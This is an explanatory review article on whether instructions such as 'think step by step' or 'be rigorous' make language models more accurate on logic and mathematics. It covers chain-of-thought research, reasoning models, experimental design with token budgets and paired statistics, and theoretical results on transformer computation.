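# Does telling a language model to reason carefully make its answers on logic and mathematics more accurate?

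## How models reason in text, and what an instruction can change

A large language model is a computer program that takes a prompt, such as a question, and produces text that is likely to follow it. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People who give them a problem in logic or mathematics often add an instruction such as "think step by step", "be rigorous", "justify every claim" or "reason like a logician". Such advice may help a person slow down and catch a mistake. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether it also makes a model's answers more accurate. Their results are hard to interpret without some idea of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

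### Why written text can affect the answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. It takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it and repeats. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

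Each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written, so text before the answer can help in two ways. The network runs again for every extra token, which adds computation before the answer appears. The text also works as storage, because a number the model writes down becomes input to every later step.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that went straight to the answer gave 27. A model that first wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 only had to add 6 to the 3 already in its text, and it wrote 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

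The dependence is easiest to see in the procedure of Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, who ran the model twice on each question. On the first run they gave it the question followed by "Let's think step by step" and collected the reasoning it wrote. On the second run they gave it the question, the same phrase, the reasoning from the first run and an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is", which the model completed. Writing $i$ for the instruction, $z$ for the reasoning text and $a$ for the answer, the chance of a given answer is

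$$P(a \mid x, i) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x, i)\, P(a \mid x, i, z).$$

The instruction appears twice in this sum. It changes which reasoning the model is likely to write, and it is still part of the input when the model produces its answer.

Before anyone studied instructions, there was already evidence that writing out intermediate steps can make a model much more accurate. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model with six billion parameters on school arithmetic. It solved 20.6% of test problems when it wrote a full solution before the answer, and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone.

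Writing out steps can also make an answer worse, because the model's mistakes become input along with its correct steps. Cobbe and colleagues argued that models that write one token at a time have no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable. This was a fair description of models in 2021, but training has since changed them a good deal in this respect. Sensible-looking reasoning also does not prove that the written steps produced the answer. Wei and colleagues said it was an open question how to fully characterise the computations behind a model's answer.

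### From worked examples to reasoning models

The reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought. The practice is slightly older than the name. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces it to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write out intermediate computations, mostly for tasks about computer programs. At the time, prompts usually included a few solved examples, each with a question and an answer. Wei and colleagues prompted models to reason in text by adding a short piece of worked reasoning between the two. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests. They preferred "chain of thought" to "explanation" because explanations usually come after an answer, and theirs came before.

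A few months later, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples. They used one fixed sentence, "Let's think step by step", for arithmetic, symbol puzzles and logic, and compared it with other wordings. Their results were the first real support for the idea that an instruction alone might improve a model's reasoning. Both groups used models that otherwise tended to answer immediately, so the examples or the instruction led the models to write reasoning that they would have left out.

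Many current models write it anyway. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought without a request for one. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published an unusually full account of how this works. The company started from a model that had only learned to continue text and gave it problems with checkable answers. The prompt told it to reason first and answer second, with no word on method or length. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A simple program gave each attempt a reward $r_i$ for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, and then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

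$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The reward did not depend on the quality or look of the reasoning, but over 10,400 training steps the chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In one published solution, the model stops in the middle of an equation, writes "Wait, wait", and goes back over its steps. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

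Models of this type now lead the field. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one answer, depending on the problem. Developers can raise or lower the amount with an effort setting, one form of what researchers call a thinking budget. They cannot turn reasoning off in some models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, though they can in the smaller GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *model guidance*. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models whose reasoning is always on.

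Such a model already thinks step by step without being asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to its earlier o-series reasoning models, says that telling them to do so is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder performance. Anthropic is more favorable to general instructions, advising that a prompt like "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person. Both companies may be right about their own models, but neither guide includes an experiment that a reader could check.

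### The style a prompt requests and the style an output displays

"Telling a model to reason carefully" conflates two things that researchers can observe separately, the style requested in the prompt and the style displayed in the model's reasoning. Requested style includes step-by-step instructions, which call for intermediate reasoning; rigour instructions, which set a standard such as strict logic or a justification for each step; and tone, which is wording that specifies neither a method nor a standard, such as politeness, urgency or a flattering role. Displayed style is how careful or formal the model's reasoning text looks, whatever the prompt requested.

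DeepSeek's model wrote self-checking text without being asked to. A request can also fail to change what a model does. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests that developers use "Please think hard before responding" to get more reasoning and "Answer directly without deliberating" to get less. But it reports that in the company's own tests, the second phrase did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above.

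The style of a model's written reasoning is also an unreliable sign of accuracy. Wei and colleagues found that their smaller models, when imitating the worked examples, wrote "fluent but illogical chains of thought" and did worse than with no reasoning at all. DeepSeek-AI's first model mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, so in a later version the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. People found the text more readable, but performance fell slightly. Language mixing is only one aspect of style, but the result shows that more readable reasoning can accompany slightly worse answers.

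OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the raw chain of thought of their newest commercial models and show users a summary of it. A user who sees orderly reasoning is reading the summary, and the text that led to the answer may look quite different.

### Four things an instruction can change

An instruction that raises accuracy could do so in four ways. It can change the amount of computation by making the model write more or fewer tokens before it answers. It can change the content of the reasoning, meaning which quantities the model works out, in what order, and whether it checks them. It can change how the model interprets the task and the standard an answer has to meet. Or it can change only the tone, so that the model writes the same steps in more formal words.

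A word problem from *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences. Someone has 10 litres of an orange drink that is two-thirds water and 15 litres of a pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. They spill one litre of the orange drink while pouring it into the pineapple drink. How much water is in the remaining 24 litres? The nine litres of orange drink left contain 6 litres of water and the pineapple drink contains 9, so the answer is 15 litres.

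Suppose the prompt asks for only the number. If the model has no hidden reasoning, this removes nearly all the intermediate computation and all the written reasoning, so a wrong answer would not show which of the two losses caused the error. A reasoning model may still work through the problem in hidden text before printing "15", in which case the instruction has perhaps changed only the visible reply.

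The default prompt is the question alone, and the output depends on the model. Pushkin and colleagues gave the drink problem to two fairly small models. Mathstral-7B, which its developers had tuned for mathematics, wrote six numbered steps and arrived at 15. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, opened with "16 liters". In the explanation that followed, it reached 15, subtracted the spilled litre a second time, and finished by reaffirming 16. The researchers chose this problem to bring out the contrast, and Llama sometimes reasons well without a prompt to do so. Llama generated plenty of tokens here, but most came after its first answer, and a longer reply would not necessarily have fixed that order or the faulty reasoning.

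Adding "think step by step" could help Llama by moving the calculation ahead of the answer, which changes both how much computation the model can do before answering and what the text contains. Mathstral already worked step by step on this problem without being told to. The phrase gives neither model new information about what the question means or what would count as a good answer.

A prompt that opens "You are a rigorous logician" and asks for a justification of every step could change all four things at once. The justifications take up more tokens. Asking for them might lead the model to state that the spilled litre contains the same share of water as the rest of the orange drink, an assumption the short solution leaves out. The role might only replace "so" with "it follows that". A model that leaves out the spill could still present its wrong total as a numbered deduction, which would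 make the error look more impressive.

The model's understanding of the standard matters little in the drink problem, since anyone who reads the question knows that the answer should be the correct amount. It matters more in logic puzzles. One example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, because plenty of things that need water are not flowers. A model asked whether the argument is "right" might reasonably say yes. The words "strict logic" make it clear that the question is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If accuracy rises when those words are added, the clearer question may explain the gain without any improvement in the model's ability to reason.

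A before-and-after comparison is therefore hard to interpret. If accuracy is five percentage points higher with the logician prompt than with the question alone, any of the four changes could account for the gain, and a shorter or plainer instruction might have achieved the same.

### The kinds of task

The evidence comes mostly from formal reasoning tasks, which are problems in logic or mathematics where explicit rules determine whether an answer or proof is correct. Chain of thought also seems to help most on these tasks. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 papers and ran their own tests on 14 models. They found strong benefits mainly on mathematics and logic, with much smaller gains elsewhere.

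Researchers most often use word problems, especially those in GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school problems built by Cobbe and colleagues. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Competition problems are harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced 12,500 of them from high-school contests, and researchers also use the AIME, an American contest whose answers are all numbers. In deduction tasks, the model must work out what follows from a set of premises. The oldest type is the syllogism, which has two premises and a conclusion, as in the case of the roses. Questions from law-school admission tests describe a situation in ordinary prose, such as rules about who may sit next to whom, and ask what must or could be true. In proof tasks, the model must write out the argument itself.

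Tests on every kind but the last usually check only the model's final answer against a key. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. This may be rare on easy problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions with correct answers, all from one model, and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence. Ignoring the reasoning matters more as the mathematics gets harder. *CrowdMath* (2026), which collects discussions among people working on open problems, criticizes existing research-level tests for checking the final answer and missing the process behind it.

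A proof can't be graded against an answer key. Either a grader reads the argument, or someone states the problem in a formal language and a computer program checks each step. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) describes miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition statements that people translated by hand into three formal languages for checking by computer. An instruction to justify every step can raise the score on an arithmetic problem only if it leads to a different number. On a proof, a grader can deduct marks for a missing justification, so the same instruction gives the model some information about how its work will be graded.

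## What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

To find out which of the four possible changes accounts for a gain, a researcher needs to vary one at a time and keep the model, questions, answer format and scoring rule the same. Published comparisons often lack these controls. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) point out in *ReasonLab* that researchers have tested prompting techniques with different models, wordings and rules for finding the answer in the output, so nobody can attribute the gains to the techniques alone.

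### Two effects of one instruction

Let $\text{Acc}(i, b)$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly with instruction $i$ and a budget of $b$ reasoning tokens. Write $i = 0$ for a neutral prompt and $b = \infty$ for a budget so large that it never matters. An instruction then has a total effect and an effect at a fixed token budget:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \text{Acc}(i, \infty) - \text{Acc}(0, \infty), \qquad \Delta_b = \text{Acc}(i, b) - \text{Acc}(0, b).$$

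Someone deciding what to type into a chat window cares about the total effect of an instruction to reason carefully. Measuring the effect at a fixed token budget helps show how much of it comes from longer answers. Suppose the instruction raises accuracy from 70% to 75% when the model can write freely. If accuracy at 1,000 tokens is 68% with or without the instruction, the gain probably depended on extra length. If the instruction still adds five points at 1,000 tokens, length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

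Subtracting one effect from the other does not isolate the effect of length, because the wording and the number of tokens may interact. For example, an instruction to check the answer may help only when the model has enough tokens to carry out the check. A cap of 1,000 tokens also does not equalise length if one prompt leads the model to use 300 tokens and another leads it to use 900, so researchers have to record how many tokens each condition used.

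*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of wording from the effect of length. When the researchers started the output of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, with the word "okay", accuracy rose and the average length grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. Two checks suggest that the extra length alone did not explain the gain. Some other openings produced about twice as many tokens as "okay" but scored lower than no opening at all. And when the researchers cut all the responses to the same length and scored them again, "okay" was ahead at every cutoff from 1,000 tokens up. Although an opening word is not an instruction, the same two checks work for instructions.

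### Four prompts and three budgets

A crossed design runs every prompt at every budget. Separating the effect of tone from that of computation takes at least four prompts. The neutral prompt contains the question and the required answer format. The tone-only prompt adds something like "Please, this really matters to me." The rigour prompt adds "Justify each step and use nothing you have not established." The length prompt adds "Write at length before you answer" but sets no standard for the answer. A role such as "You are a brilliant logician" makes a poor tone-only prompt because it implies such a standard.

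The experiment then tests each prompt with no reasoning, a capped reasoning budget and a free one, which makes twelve conditions on the same questions. With no reasoning, the model cannot write better steps, so if the rigour prompt still improves accuracy, that would suggest the model understood the task better, as could happen with the argument about roses and flowers. If the length and rigour prompts improve accuracy equally with a free budget but not under the cap, the likely cause is extra computation. If the rigour prompt produces more accurate answers than the length prompt with a similar number of tokens, the content of the reasoning probably improved. If the tone-only prompt does as well as the rigour prompt in all three settings, the request for justification did not improve accuracy.

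Software has to enforce the reasoning budgets, because asking for them in the prompt does not work well. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), models asked for 256 reasoning tokens produced 433, and they fell short of generous budgets. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) describes a firmer method, in which the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning when the model reaches the limit, and the model goes on to its answer. Preet and colleagues set aside 4,096 tokens for the answer and added 1,024, 8,192 or 24,576 for reasoning. On models with a separate reasoning channel, this kept a long chain of thought from using up the space for the answer.

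### When a cap cuts the reasoning off

A single cap on reasoning and answer together can produce a large difference that has little to do with the quality of the reasoning. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small model that can answer with or without a separate stretch of reasoning, on the school problems of GSM8K. With a limit of 512 tokens it solved 93.1% of them without that stretch and 56.9% with it. Only 37.4% of the chains of thought finished in time. Those reached the right answer 99.0% of the time, and the unfinished ones 31.8%. Writing $F(b)$ for the share of chains that finish within $b$ tokens, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_t$ for accuracy on finished and unfinished ones,

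$$\text{Acc}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + (1 - F(b))\,\alpha_t = 0.374 \times 0.990 + 0.626 \times 0.318 \approx 0.569.$$

A cap could make a rigour instruction look harmful. Suppose the instruction lengthens the reasoning so that only 25% of chains finish, and the other two figures stay the same. The formula then gives an accuracy of 48.6%, eight points lower, even though the model reasons just as well as before.

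Tight token caps are a serious problem on harder mathematics. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a cap of 2,048 tokens cut Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and that 93.3% of its attempts hit the cap. A comparison of prompts under such a cap would mostly measure which prompt gets the model to finish sooner. A larger cap helps but may not be enough. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a replication attempt, found that one model left 22% of its reasoning chains unfinished on a sample of competition problems even with a cap of 4,096 tokens.

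A better remedy is to pass the unfinished reasoning to a second run that only has to produce an answer. On 500 problems from the MATH collection, Nie and colleagues got 74.0% with a version of this method and 71.0% with ordinary reasoning under a 4,096-token cap. Researchers can also report, for each condition, the share of attempts the cap cut off and how much worse those attempts did. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports these figures. In its worst case, the cap cut off 48.5% of a model's attempts, and those succeeded 45 percentage points less often than the rest.

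### Why long and short answers are not comparable after the fact

Comparing the long and short answers a model ordinarily gives is easier than running an experiment, but it does not hold the difficulty of the questions fixed. Hard questions tend to draw longer reasoning and also have lower accuracy, so the large gap this comparison often shows does not establish that brevity makes a model accurate. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), chains of thought under 256 tokens led to the right answer more than 80% of the time, and those over 1,024 tokens less than 30% of the time.

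Comparing answers reached by long and short reasoning can be misleading if the model reasons at length mostly on hard questions. In an invented example, a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions. With short reasoning it solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and long reasoning raises each rate by five percentage points. The model reasons at length on 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones. It then gets 78 of its 100 short answers right (72 easy, 6 hard) and 47 of its 100 long answers right (19 easy, 28 hard). Long reasoning looks 31 points worse, although it helps on both kinds of question.

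*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) controls for differences in difficulty between questions by sampling many answers to each question and subtracting that question's average length and accuracy before relating the two. The comparison is still observational, and a model may write more on the attempts where it gets stuck. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that one model's negative link between length and accuracy vanished once they compared only answers that followed the same plan. Length is also an unreliable measure of difficulty, since *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found many long chains of thought on questions that several models could answer with little or no reasoning. It is safer for the researcher to assign the prompt and compare all the answers to one prompt with all the answers to another.

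### Other ways to get a false difference

A step-by-step instruction can look more effective than it is when the baseline forbids reasoning. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) uses two baselines on 198 graduate-level science questions. One told the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking", and "Think step by step" improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score by 13.5% over that baseline. The other gave the question alone, and most models wrote some reasoning anyway. A gain over the first baseline therefore combines the benefit of the instruction with the harm of the ban. The second baseline also dropped the required answer format, so it differs from the step-by-step prompt in both format and instruction.

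A fair comparison uses several wordings of each style to estimate how much phrasing matters. If a single polite prompt beats a single neutral one, the cause might be politeness or some accident of the phrasing. Preet and colleagues tried five prompts that call for reasoning on eight models that were not already reasoning. All five beat a prompt that asked only for the answer, by 3.92 to 4.69 points. Since prompts of the same style differed by up to 0.77 points, a one-point difference between two tones would mean little.

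Most tests use a program to find the final answer in the model's text, and the program can miss it if a new instruction changes where or how the answer appears. One technique in *ReasonLab* has the model write its own practice questions first, each with an answer in the required format. Reading the first answer in the output instead of the last changed that technique's score by more than 30 points and every other technique's score by 0.2 points or less. Pushkin and colleagues also had trouble with answer extraction. Some of these failures occur because the output reaches its token limit before the model gives an answer. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found no answer to extract in 9.8% of outputs with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and in 3.3% with a limit of 5,120.

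When a person or another model grades the reasoning, text that looks careful may get marks it does not deserve. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of mathematics solutions. One model judged 96.0% of solutions correctly when it had 10 tokens for its verdict and 85.5% when it had 8,192. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong answer, where plausible steps misled it. Wang and Reid used two automatic checkers to decide whether a rewritten solution kept the reasoning of the original. One checker, a language model, accepted wordy rewrites more readily than concise ones. The other, which was more mechanical, did the opposite. Graders should not know which prompt produced a solution, though its style may give it away.

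**Question difficulty.** If the model scores 97% with a neutral prompt, no instruction can add more than three points. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy varied with the length of reasoning mainly on questions the model solved some of the time, and hardly at all on very easy questions or the hardest ones. A test of instructions therefore needs plenty of questions that the model solves only sometimes. Researchers should pick them using runs that do not count toward the result, because otherwise lucky and unlucky answers will influence which questions are included.

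**Contaminated benchmarks.** Models may have seen popular test questions and their answers in training, so the best protection is to test on new problems. Even the 2025 AIME questions came out before the training cutoffs of several models in *ReasonLab*. A model that has memorised an answer will probably give it whatever the prompt says, which would push the measured effect of any instruction toward zero.

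**Models that ignore the instruction.** Preet and colleagues checked their logs and found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they had requested no reasoning, using an average of 1,369 tokens when it did. They left the model out of their comparison of reasoning with no reasoning. In the crossed design, researchers need to check the logs for every condition. If a model follows an instruction on only some questions, they should still count all of them, because the questions where it complied may be easier.

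### How many questions a test needs

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if it is too small. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In his example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Treating the ten answers as ten independent questions makes the result look more precise than it is. He advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the model's "temperature" setting, because that can change the model's behaviour and even make scores vary more across questions.

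Because both prompts face the same questions, the right analysis is a paired comparison. The standard one for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe for comparing language systems. It ignores every question on which the two conditions agree. If $b$ questions are right only with the instruction and $c$ only without it, the test statistic is

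$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a rigour prompt and a neutral prompt agree on 180 of 200 questions, and the rigour prompt wins 14 of the other 20. That is a gain of four points, which many people would find convincing. But $\chi^2 = 8^2/20 = 3.2$, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

The same reasoning gives the number of questions to plan for. If $d$ is the share of questions on which the conditions differ and $\delta$ is the effect sought, then

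$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\, d}{\delta^2}.$$

For a 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With $d = 0.10$, finding a two-point effect takes $2.80^2 \times 0.10 / 0.02^2 \approx 1{,}960$ questions. Turning the formula around gives the smallest effect that a test of a given size will usually find, with one answer per question:

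| Number of questions | Conditions differ on 10% | Conditions differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 500 (a common subset of MATH) | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,319 (the GSM8K test set) | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 5,000 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

The 2025 AIME set has 30 questions, for which the formula gives 16 points. If two prompts produce different results on only 10% of the questions, their scores can differ by at most 10 points, so a single run on the contest provides almost no evidence about the effect of a small change in wording.

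Small samples can also make the worse method look better. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared two ways of choosing video frames for a model. This is not a reasoning test, but the same statistics apply. One method scored 1.2 points higher on 900 questions, but when Lin drew 20,000 random sets of 200 from those questions, the other method scored higher in 35.8% of the sets.

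The crossed design also raises the risk of false positives, because it involves many comparisons. Testing three prompts against the neutral one at three budgets takes nine tests. If no instruction had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%. Holm's correction reduces this risk by ordering the nine $p$-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026) describes software that applies the correction to every comparison, including any the user might prefer not to report.

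To show that an instruction has no meaningful effect, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance and show that the effect lies inside it. A nonsignificant result is not enough. Lin could rule out differences of five points but not three. Comparing the neutral prompt with itself also helps, because if the analysis finds an effect there, something is wrong with the analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used this kind of check on two samples from the same model.

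### A well-built example from chemistry

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues took most of these precautions in an October 2026 experiment, reported in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-8B in three stages to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The model learned first from a larger model's explanations, then from its own correct answers, and finally from pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers. After each stage, the researchers tested three additions to the prompt. "Commit" told the model to settle on its first well-supported conclusion. "Consider alternatives" asked for at least two possible products and a check for mistakes. "Think more" began "Work through this carefully and at length" and also asked for a check.

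The control was a fresh run of the same prompt without the added sentences. Every condition covered the same 5,000 reactions, with eight answers to each. When the researchers reran the first-stage model with no change to the prompt, 41.8% of its correct answers became wrong and 17.2% of its wrong answers became right. Since about 29% were correct at first, roughly 24% of the outcomes changed by chance. The smallest effect the test could detect would have been about two percentage points with one answer per reaction, but eight answers kept the standard error to at most 0.25 points and lowered that threshold to about 0.7 points.

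| Added instruction | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Mean tokens, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 29.0% | 38.8% | 41.3% | 488 |
| Commit (change) | −1.03 | −0.82 | −0.49 | 451 |
| Consider alternatives (change) | +0.14 | −0.69 | −0.46 | 516 |
| Think more (change) | −0.90 | −0.26 | −0.42 | 651 |

No instruction significantly improved accuracy at any stage. Accuracy fell significantly in six of the nine comparisons when each was tested separately, and in four after Holm's correction. "Think more" did make the model's output a third longer after the first stage. "Consider alternatives" more than doubled the rate of phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", which made the output look more careful but did not make it more accurate.

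After the first stage, the small losses from the "commit" and "think more" instructions came from answers the scorer could not read. Among readable answers, both instructions scored about one point above the control. These gains are not good evidence that the instructions help, because dropping the unreadable answers is a selection made after the fact, and neither gain would be statistically significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

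The experiment measured only the total effect of each instruction. It had no matched token budget or tone-only prompt, and it tested only one wording of each instruction. The prompt already included an instruction to revise the reasoning if the product seemed implausible, so the additions tested extra emphasis. The researchers had trained the model on short explanations that rarely included any reconsideration, which may be why requests to reconsider did not help.

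Chemistry is not a formal reasoning task either. The scorer compared each answer with the product recorded in a patent reaction dataset, and no explicit rules determine that product from the prompt. The records often leave out the substance that drives the reaction, and 28.8% of the test prompts listed no reagents. A logic puzzle or word problem normally includes everything needed to solve it, so a model has more information to reason from. The chemistry result is a good reason to doubt that asking for more thought always helps, but it is only weak evidence about logic and mathematics.

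## More computation without a change of style

In the chemistry experiment, the "think more" instruction made the model's output a third longer but no more accurate. Yet writing out 23 − 20 before adding 6 does help a model, so extra tokens must sometimes help. They could do so by holding intermediate results, or just by allowing the network to do more computation. Researchers have separated these two explanations, first in theory and then by giving models extra tokens that carry no information about the problem.

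### Why writing a result down adds a step

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. To produce each token, the model sends the text so far through the stack once. Each layer can combine information from many positions in the text, but it can use only what the layer below has already computed. A model with 60 layers therefore performs about 60 sequential rounds of computation per token. A longer question adds positions, but the model processes them in parallel, so the number of rounds stays the same.

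In a shell game, for example, a ball starts under the first of five cups. Someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 5, then 5 and 2, then 1 and 4, and finally 2 and 4. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces 3, 3, 5, 2, 2, 4. Each position depends only on the previous position and one swap, so a few layers are enough to compute it, however long the game lasts.

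A model that must answer immediately has to get from the six swaps to "4" in one pass through its layers. It can save rounds by merging neighbouring swaps in parallel. Three rounds of merging turn six swaps into three combined moves, then two, then one. A game of 64 swaps takes six rounds and a game of 1,024 takes ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a model has a fixed number of layers, so any given model will fail on a long enough game unless there is a better shortcut. Other long problems are much easier to do in parallel. For example, a model can count the swaps that involve cup 3 by inspecting every swap at once and adding up the results, because their order doesn't matter.

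TC⁰ is the class of problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve. More exactly, circuits of constant depth can solve them using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially with the size of the input. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, one pass through a transformer stays within TC⁰. Tracking shuffled items belongs to the class NC¹, which theorists generally conjecture contains problems outside TC⁰. The limits on direct answers described here depend on that conjecture.

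Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a general form of the shell game, in which the model must combine a sequence of rearrangements of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate for guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote the running result after each rearrangement could solve the task. To test whether the written steps helped because they gave the model more to learn from during training, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back as input. Those models did much worse than the ones with a chain of thought, especially when they had few layers.

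The paper's main theorem explains the advantage. For any circuit with $T$ gates, some transformer of constant depth can reproduce the circuit's output by writing $T$ tokens. Each token records the value of one gate, and the next pass reads that value as ordinary input at the bottom of the stack. If the model has $L$ layers and writes $T$ reasoning tokens, the number of sequential rounds available is roughly

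$$L \times (T + 1),$$

compared with $L$ for an immediate answer.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for two ordinary mathematical tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. If the conjecture holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can answer these problems directly at every length. But a transformer of constant size can write out the full derivation, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations, because each line needs only a small change to the line before.

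How much power a chain of thought adds depends on its length relative to the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that for an input of length $n$, a chain of about $\log n$ steps adds little. A chain proportional to $n$ is enough to follow the cups. Chains of polynomial length let transformers solve exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

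All three papers prove that suitable transformers exist, which doesn't mean that training will find them or that a prompt will bring out the ability. A newer result applies to every transformer, however its developers trained it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of constant depth can reach on it. If someone replaces a model's finished chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or a restatement of the question, then

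$$\text{accuracy without the chain} \le \text{ceiling of the task}.$$

For one version of the shuffling problem, with 60 possible outcomes, the accuracy ceiling is about 1.7%, the rate for random guessing. Experiments with small transformers matched the theory's predictions. Models that learned to write the running result solved inputs of every length tested, from 8 moves to 128, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased those written results. Models that learned to answer directly did well only on short inputs, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

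### What filler can add

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, are placed between the question and the answer. Since they are the same for every question, the model can process them all in a single pass along with the question. They add positions where the model can compute in parallel, but they don't record any results for a later pass to use. This is true even if the model prints the dots itself, because it learns nothing about the problem from reading back a dot. In the shell game, dots might give the model more places to merge swaps in parallel, but it still has to finish merging them within the same number of layers.

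Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that this extra width can be useful. They used a puzzle called 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero in each position when only the last digit of each sum counts. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to ten in both positions. A list of 12 items has 220 possible triples. The work is easy to split up, since the model can use each dot to check one pair of items for a third that completes it.

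On lists of 12, a small transformer with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with filler but only 66%, close to chance, without it, even though the researchers trained the version without filler for five times as long. However, the model learned to use filler only when its training data also included worked solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Trained on filler examples alone, it did no better than a model without filler. When later steps in the worked solutions depended on earlier ones, the model failed to learn to use filler in eight of nine runs. Most mathematical writing has this dependence between steps, so ordinary training might not teach a model to use filler.

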